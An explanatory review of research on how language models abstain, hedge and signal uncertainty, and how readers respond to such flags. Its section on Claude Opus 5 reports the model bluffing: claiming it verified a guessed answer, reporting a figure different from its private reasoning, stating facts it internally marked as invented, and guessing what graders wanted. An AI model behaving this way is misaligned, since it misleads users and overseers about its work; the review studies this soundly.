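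The form of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold as a probability, and their large models responded to it. Wang and colleagues and *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a penalty, which a model has to convert into a threshold, and found little response. Moon's small models ignored the threshold even when it was a probability, so size or training presumably matters as well. To explain the contrast with I-CALM, Moon also suggests that whether abstaining is rewarded at all may matter more than the size of the reward. An operator who puts a threshold in a system message should therefore test several values before relying on it, since a high rate of abstention at one value does not show that the model would respond to another.

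### Whether hedges track confidence

A model can also act on its confidence through its choice of words. Earlier tests of faithful uncertainty judged hedges by how people read them, so they could underrate a model that always uses "perhaps" for the same level of confidence, but not the level people take it to mean. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency.

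The researchers asked the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling, as in the earlier tests. They then averaged that confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase, such as "I think". If the phrase has a stable meaning for the model, the average should predict the model's confidence the next time it uses the phrase.

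Results were fairly good within a single dataset, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points, but errors grew to between 12 and 29 points across datasets. GPT-5's error, for example, rose from 11 points to 26. The average confidence behind different phrases was also similar, so a reader would learn little from seeing one hedge instead of another.

Most models ranked their phrases in much the same order across datasets, but largely because the rankings included sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether these models hedge is therefore some indication of their confidence, but their choice of hedge is a much weaker one. This is a problem for any system that relies on models to grade their doubt in words without training them to do so. It is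 not evidence against methods such as FUT, which teach a model what each phrase should mean.

### Unstated doubt in Claude Opus 5

Sampling reveals a model's doubt only indirectly, but when a model reasons before it answers, the doubt sometimes appears in the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, describes a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

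Anthropic found them by reviewing the last phase of the model's reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised about 1.5 million training episodes in several rounds and picked out recurring or unusual behaviour. Claude models then read about 400 of the transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable claims.

In one transcript, Claude was answering a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed that the answer to this familiar type of puzzle was usually B, noted that it could not see the pattern clearly, and settled on B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals aligned when the cube was folded, as if it had checked. Most of the cases involved mathematics. More rarely, Claude gave a final answer that differed from the one it had reached in private. In one episode, it settled repeatedly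 on a score of 0.85 and then reported 0.82 without explanation.

Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use were seriously misleading about how Claude had reached its answer, but that is a narrower fault in a different setting, so the figure cannot be used as the missing rate. People who tried the model before its release also complained that it made overconfident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the report, and the review included the objection that the draft understated internal measurements of this pattern.

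The report does not establish a cause. It notes that Claude sometimes used cues in a problem to guess what the grader wanted, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that models bluff when a lucky guess earns full marks. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic repeatedly found that Claude internally represented invented facts as fabrications while stating them, in transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. These transcripts are not a representative sample, but they suggest that some of the model's false statements were not honest mistakes.

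Anthropic calls the overconfident answers the clearest concerning pattern in its training review. It still rates Claude Opus 5's overall alignment risk as very low, and reports that the model did better than its recent predecessors on most measures of honesty towards users. Anthropic's existing test of overconfidence did not reveal the problem. Claude Opus 5 got a nearly perfect score on that test, which checks whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic plans to develop new measures.

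## What abstention costs in current models

Language models differ widely in how readily they answer when unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, makes it possible to count what users gain and lose from a cautious model.

### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The results therefore apply to hard questions, and a typical chatbot user will see fewer errors.

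Models answer questions from memory, without web search or other tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Another language model then gives each reply one of four grades.

| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
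| "24.8" | Correct | 1 |
| "25" | Partially correct | 0 |
| "28.0" | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | 0 |

The net score, which Artificial Analysis also calls the Omniscience Index, is the average number of points per 100 questions. The scoring follows Chow's rule with an error penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The rubric is not an open one, because the prompt does not state the penalty.

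When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. The problem is now less serious because the best models score far above zero.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also compares results on the public questions, which developers could train on, with results on the private ones. Across 86 models, the two net scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that training on the public questions has distorted the ranking.

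### Why the hallucination rate misleads on its own

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted).

This rate is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model that never abstains and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, whether it gets 20% or 95% of the questions right.

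The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two figures is the number of wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. The other 9 responses were partial answers or abstentions, so the model gave wrong answers to about 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 57%. If the model learned the answers to five of those 9 questions, it would get 84 right and still get 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%.

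The next table compares Fable 5.2 with four models from the original test. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from published accuracy and hallucination rates, some of which come from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
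| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but it gave more than twice as many wrong answers, even though its questions were easier. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, but it got more questions wrong than right and would have scored higher by never answering.

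Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, shows the same contrast. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, it came first on accuracy and net score but 15th on the measure based on hallucination rate.

A model that knows very little can do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, scored a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the current leaderboard, so it abstained on or partly answered 92% of the questions it didn't get right. Its net score is above zero only if it got more than about 7.4% of all questions right. At 5% accuracy, it would give 5 right answers and nearly 8 wrong ones per 100 questions.

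The rate is still useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, so the gap between 81% and 64% reflects a difference of about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. When accuracy differs, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is easier to interpret. It equals the accuracy minus the net score.

### When the more cautious model is the better choice

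Google's Gemini 4 Argon is far more cautious than Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis puts its hallucination rate at 4%, almost the lowest of any model. Its accuracy is less certain, because the figure of about 48% comes from a vendor's comparison table, not Artificial Analysis. If that figure is right, Argon answers about 2 in 100 questions wrongly and abstains or answers partially on about 50.

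Argon therefore gives about 10 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 and 31 fewer right ones. With an error penalty of L, their scores per 100 questions are

Fable 5.2: 79 − 12L

Argon: 48 − 2L.

The two are equal when 10L = 31, so at a penalty of about 3.1. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of 76%.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
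| 0 | 0% | 79 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The ratio of harm to good is probably well below three for a researcher who will check every answer before using it, but probably above three for someone who acts on an answer about a drug dose without checking it. Fable 5.2 becomes worse than no answers once the ratio exceeds about 6.6, whereas Argon remains useful up to about 24.

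The break-even point depends on Argon's accuracy. At 40% accuracy, the models would tie at a penalty of about 4.1, or a threshold of 80%. At 55%, they would tie at a penalty of about 2.4, or a threshold of 70%. The basic pattern would stay the same, since a hallucination rate of 4% means at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions whatever the accuracy.

The ranking may also vary by subject. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model by its results in the relevant domain. A hospital, for example, would repeat the calculation using only scores on health questions.

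### Could a filter do better?

An operator who wants fewer errors could use Fable 5.2 with software that withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, instead of choosing the cautious model.

Yona and colleagues' simulation gives a rough idea of whether this would beat Argon. Removing four fifths of the errors also removed 52% of the right answers when the AUROC was 0.71 and 28% when it was 0.85. Removing the same share of Fable 5.2's errors would reduce them from 12 to between 2 and 3, close to Argon's level.

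| System | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 with a filter, AUROC 0.71 | 38 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 |
| Fable 5.2 with a filter, AUROC 0.85 | 57 | 2–3 |

Argon falls between the two. A filter that performs at the top of the usual range for factual questions would make Fable 5.2 the better choice unless penalties were very high, while one at the bottom would leave Argon ahead. This estimate may overstate how well the filter would work, because Fable 5.2 has already declined some questions and its remaining errors may be the ones that show the fewest signs of uncertainty.

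The bold model suits an operator who serves users with different needs and can build a good filter, because no filter can recover answers that a cautious model never wrote. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has no such filter, so the developer's choice between a bold and a cautious model matters more to them.

### Do fewer errors have to cost right answers?

Models can hallucinate less without giving many fewer right answers. Claude 4.1 Opus gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5 and only 3 fewer right ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra also had much lower hallucination rates than their predecessors, with little or no loss of accuracy.

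If earlier models were making many wild guesses, models that abstain more should make far fewer errors while losing few correct answers. For example, withholding answers that have a 10% chance of being right removes, on average, nine errors for every correct answer lost. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini fit this pattern.

As a model becomes more cautious, it loses more right answers for each error it avoids, because once the wild guesses are gone, the remaining answers are more likely to be right. Withholding answers with a 75% chance of being right loses three right answers for every error removed, which is about the ratio between Fable 5.2 and Argon.

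These comparisons do not isolate the effect of abstention, however, because the models also differ in which facts they have learned. Argon's 31 missing right answers include some that it withheld and others that it would have got wrong anyway. Abstention likewise may not explain Claude 4.5 Haiku's low accuracy, since it may have learned fewer facts than Claude 4.1 Opus. A user can choose between the models using the break-even penalty, but it does not measure how much either would gain or lose from a change in its abstention policy.

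Unchanged accuracy does not prove that abstention lost no correct answers. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, a new model learns the answers to five that its predecessor did not know, but abstains on five that its predecessor answered correctly. The two models have the same accuracy, so comparing their scores does not reveal the five lost answers.

Better knowledge and reasoning can reduce errors without any such loss. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% between its High and Max reasoning settings, and its net score rose from 64 to 67. The share of wrong answers therefore fell slightly, from about 13% to 12%. Rounding could account for that fall, but there is no sign that the extra right answers came from bolder guessing. The drawback is the extra computation.

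Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than larger ones. This fits the evidence from training experiments that developers can change how often a model abstains without changing its knowledge.

### A newer model that abstains less

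Newer models do not always abstain more than their predecessors. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but above that of every other Claude model at the time. Anthropic ran the test for its September 2026 system card, which covers Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards.

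Anthropic notes that the difference from Mythos 5 is within the error bars. The public set had 600 questions at launch. At that size, chance alone could move a score of 57 by nearly 7 points either way.

Even so, the result gives a rough estimate of the effect of the lost caution. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so a nearly unchanged score means that the additional right and wrong answers almost cancelled out. If the two models otherwise performed alike, the extra answers were right about half the time. Such answers help a user if an error does less harm than a right answer does good. With a penalty of three points per error, each extra answer would lower the score by one point on average.

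The cause could be a change in how readily the model guesses, in how well it recognises what it doesn't know, or in both. Counts of right and wrong answers cannot show which explanation is right. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of, which makes the first explanation plausible, but that was a different model.

Mythos 5.1 did better on some other measures of hallucination. In Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models hold long test conversations with the model, it was less likely than earlier models to invent the contents of files, tool outputs or users' messages. It also falsely claimed to have completed a task less often. A developer can therefore reduce fabrication in one setting while the model guesses more in another, and a single hallucination score would not show the difference.

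Anthropic replaced these models in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new pair as also sharing one underlying model, so Fable 5.2's results are a reasonable guide to Mythos 5.2's. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 on the harder, revised questions suggests an improvement on Mythos 5.1's 57. But it still got about 12 questions in 100 wrong and abstained on at most 9, even though the prompt stated that abstaining was better than an error.

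### How much do deployed models over-abstain?

AA-Omniscience cannot measure over-abstention, because it never makes a model answer the questions it declined.

If Gemini 4 Argon could have correctly answered half of the roughly 50 questions on which it abstained or answered partially, answering all of them would add 25 correct answers and raise its accuracy to 73%, but it would also add 25 errors. This would leave its score unchanged at a penalty of 1 per error and lower it by 50 points at a penalty of 3. Many over-abstentions can therefore be consistent with a sensible policy if the model cannot distinguish which of its doubtful answers are right.

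The most direct evidence remains Zong and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 mini, in which the share of correct answers the model withheld depended heavily on the reward for abstaining. The experiment tested one small model with unusual prompts, so it is weak evidence about over-abstention in everyday use.

Models probably abstain less in everyday use than on AA-Omniscience, because the test's prompt invites them to admit ignorance and few users do that. Kim and colleagues found that models expressed doubt much more often when given such an invitation. The test also provides little evidence about whether cautious models decline easy questions, because its own questions are so hard.

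The test also treats some flagged answers as abstentions. In one of its grading examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model says it doesn't know, but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted", the same as a bare "I don't know". A user would learn more from the reply with the two names, so the net score understates the value of a model that gives its doubtful guesses with a warning.

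The downside of an abstention also depends on what happens next. If the system can search the web, "I don't know" can lead to a search instead of ending the exchange. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such systems may suit models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have less knowledge but more often detect when they lack an answer. If the search succeeds, the downside is a delay and some extra computation.

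A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which here means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that wrongly expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. A model that declines to guess what the letters stand for could search for "MCP" itself or ask the user, which would do much less harm than that mistake.

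## Do uncertainty flags help the people who read them?

AA-Omniscience gives no credit for a guess flagged as uncertain. Whether such a guess deserves credit depends on how readers respond, because a flag prevents harm only if they check the claim or give it less weight. Experiments show that hedges can make people rely less on wrong answers, but the effect is often small and depends heavily on the wording.

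### An early experiment with hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people in the US answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its eight answers were right. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

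| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people agreed with the AI about half the time when it was wrong.

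Hedges also led some people to check. When an answer included a first-person hedge, 34% said they had based their own answer partly on a web search, compared with 23% without one.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. Readers benefited because they became warier of a system that was wrong half the time. Hedging at random would help much less with a more accurate system, and hedges that tracked the model's confidence might help more.

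### Hedging compared with silence

The group without AI answers gives a rough idea of how well people would do if the AI declined a question, which nobody in this experiment saw it do. The next table compares this group's accuracy with that of people who saw an answer. For each of the two kinds of hedge, the table counts only the answers that contained it.

| What the reader saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Silence is better if the answer's chance of being right is below |
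|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hedge | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 76% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 53% |
| No answer | 77.9% | 64.7% | |

The last column follows from the other two. If p is the chance that the AI's answer is right, readers who see the answer with a first-person hedge will be right 89.2p + 52.0(1 − p) percent of the time, and readers who see no answer will be right 77.9p + 64.7(1 − p) percent of the time. The hedged answer therefore helps readers only when p is above about 53%. If the same held for biographies, a model should include the date of Elin Strand's first book with a flag, since its 55% chance of being right is just above that threshold, and leave out her year of death, which has a 30% chance.

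These thresholds are rough, because Kim, Liao and colleagues did not test this comparison and a difference of a few points in any of the figures would change the thresholds considerably. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question also arrives at the right one, which is not true when the question asks for a date. People without AI answers also did well because 93% of them relied on a web search, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. A user whose chatbot declines a question may not bother to search.

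### What readers infer from an explanation

Readers can tell little about how sure a model is from its usual wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the two main experiments, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, using the probabilities it gave to the options for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia.

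The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. However, readers of long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer and the hedge.

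Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They did this by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match, not by running a separate trial. In those judgements, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Although people's estimates improved when the wording matched the model's confidence, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues explain that these readers lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them.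 Readers can use a flag to decide which claims to check, but they also need a way to check them.

### Labels, percentages and highlights

The largest of these experiments found that flags had only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg twice a day, five times the usual starting dose. Each screenshot had no flag, or it had a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of the answer's sources, or those icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

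People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Confidence labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, by about 0.13 standard deviations, but accuracy ratings did not clearly differ between the two formats. Most of the eight people interviewed beforehand said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. The experiment measured impressions, not decisions, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked an answer, for example by looking up a dose.

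More detailed flags are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no flags. The others saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or individual words shaded darker red for greater uncertainty.

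| Flag | Agreed with the model | Own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 73% | 65% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been verified. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without flags, and searched the web less. No kind of flag had a clear effect on accuracy.

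The flags themselves may have been poor, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods without selecting for quality. They note that the uncertainty scores from these methods are often too low when the model is wrong.

Highlighting worked much better on a task that the model tended to get wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare products with the help of a language model. One comparison was difficult for the model, which typically gave a large SUV a very small cargo space because it had used the measurement with the seats up. Only 26% of people got this task right without confidence highlighting, compared with 53% when the tool highlighted only low confidence and 58% when it highlighted both high and low confidence. On two routine tasks, where the model was reliable, accuracy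 was high with or without highlighting. A good flag should have these effects, but the benefit appeared on a single task that the researchers chose because the model was likely to fail.

### The same hedge, different readings

A model that hedges consistently can still mislead, because readers interpret the same hedge differently. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it in a simulated trivia task.

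| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Readers agreed about the phrases at either end of the scale but split almost evenly over "I'm pretty sure". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, readers seem to recognise strong doubt much more reliably than moderate doubt. This is a problem for methods such as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which uses nine grades of hedge.

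Percentages are ambiguous too. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a chatbot's "confidence" as the chance that its answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should explain what the number means and how they arrived at it.

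### Too many flags

Readers can learn to ignore a warning that appears all the time. Villavicencio and colleagues note that all the major chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes, yet people often accept wrong answers without question. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems partly because they "overlook cues signalling errors".

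Flagging correct claims as uncertain can lead readers to reject them. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered readers' accuracy from 95% to 83%, while a first-person hedge lowered it by 3 or 4 points. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject more right ones. They also cite one in which removing false statements from answers increased readers' trust, though a model would first have to detect the false statements.

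Confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, as Yona and colleagues stress, so some flags will always fall on correct claims. These false alarms make up a larger share of flags as models improve. The model in the earlier example got 60 of 100 questions right and flagged 40 answers, of which 10 were right. It flagged 75% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, and a quarter of its flags were false alarms. If a better model got 90 questions right and flagged at the same rates, it would flag 7 or 8 wrong answers and 15 right ones. A reader who checked all its flags would find nothing wrong about two thirds of the time.

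Such a reader would probably stop checking eventually, but these experiments can't show it because each tested people in a single session of one to 40 questions. Kim, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly.

One remedy is to show fewer flags and put the most important first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that collects the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains why each may be wrong and suggests what to do about it. They compared it with ordinary confidence cues in a test where 18 people had limited capacity to check an answer before passing it on. People using the tool checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study is small, but its results fit the other evidence that readers need help deciding what to do about a doubt as well as noticing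 it.

### Pressure to sound confident

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid the hedges that work best. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges made participants more accurate but less willing to use the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness (3.36), but they did less to prevent errors.

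Training can build the same preference into a model. Developers often ask people to choose between responses, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may teach models to give overly convincing explanations, because people prefer long and detailed ones. They also suggest another possible cause: after writing an answer, a model continues with whatever text best fits it, and so justifies the answer. Their experiments test neither idea. Reward models, which learn from such choices, provide more direct support for the first because they often favour confident responses, as noted earlier.

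Raters might favour confidence less if they knew which answers were right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people initially rated confident answers slightly higher. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Whether the answer was right affected trust far more than how confident it had sounded. This suggests that developers should have raters check the facts before choosing between responses, though that would make each judgement slower and more expensive.

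People do not dislike every kind of hedge. For example, human judges preferred answers produced with MetaFaith's instructions to answers produced with a simpler request to hedge. Because both sets of answers came from requests to hedge, the result does not show that people prefer hedged answers to confident ones.

### Missing caveats on public questions

The experiments test flags that researchers added. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead studied the answers that chatbots give to the public. It asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency and transparency. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty.

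Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive questions Full Fact tested. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases, a model gave clearly inconsistent answers.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once cannot see that it would have answered differently the next day. Repeated sampling could reveal this inconsistency, and the chatbot could then flag it. Answers that are out of date or apply only in one place need a different kind of caveat. A model may be very confident about a rule that holds only in England, but a reader in Scotland would learn little from "I'm 90% sure". A useful caveat would include where the rule applies and when the model's information dates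 from.

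## Do the methods work beyond short factual questions?

Most experiments on abstention and flags ask for one short fact. Real requests often leave something out, need a long answer, or go to a model that can search the web. For example, the right answer to some of Full Fact's questions depends on where in the UK the user lives, which the user may not mention. There is less evidence about these kinds of request, and much of it comes from models that are now about a year old.

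### Questions without a definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, and sorts the questions into six kinds. In the table, the question about the dog comes from the paper and the others are illustrations.

| Kind of question | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
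| Answer unknown | How many people will live on Mars in 2100? | Nothing |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Correcting the premise |
| Out-of-date knowledge | Who is the health minister? | A web search |
| Subjective | Is it better to live in a city? | Setting out the considerations |
| Missing details | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | Asking for the dog's weight |
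| Unclear intent | What time does the match start? | Asking which match |

Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including one that adds a caveat or answers only part of the question. Their results therefore cover flagging uncertainty as well as declining to answer. Their main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. A small language model grades the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

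No model did well on every set of questions. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but close to zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning training made the models more accurate. The researchers had made some of the mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

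Newer models have improved, but not steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the AbstentionBench questions it should not have answered, up from 44% for o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context on health questions than GPT-5.2. This made its replies more precise when the user had already given enough information, but worse when something might be missing.

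In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and some invented. The models abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it named the wrong paper for a researcher it recognised. The result also supports the earlier warning that a model can be good at spotting unanswerable questions and still invent facts it never learned.

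In the same test, GPT-5.2 abstained more often with reasoning turned on, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often.

### How reasoning can hide doubt

Suppose a problem says that Maria works 40 hours a week and asks for her weekly pay, but leaves out her hourly rate. A model might notice the gap, assume $20 an hour and answer "$800". If there is a 10% chance that the rate is $20, the answer has about a 10% chance of being right. But once the model has written "$20" in its reasoning, the rest is simple arithmetic, so it may give "$800" a probability close to 100%, which doesn't reflect the uncertainty about the rate.

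In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models invent missing details in this way. The models also expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

An operator could look for doubt in a model's reasoning, but this produces false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their grader the reasoning as well, it more often counted models as abstaining on questions they could have answered. This happened most with a model whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and question its own work.

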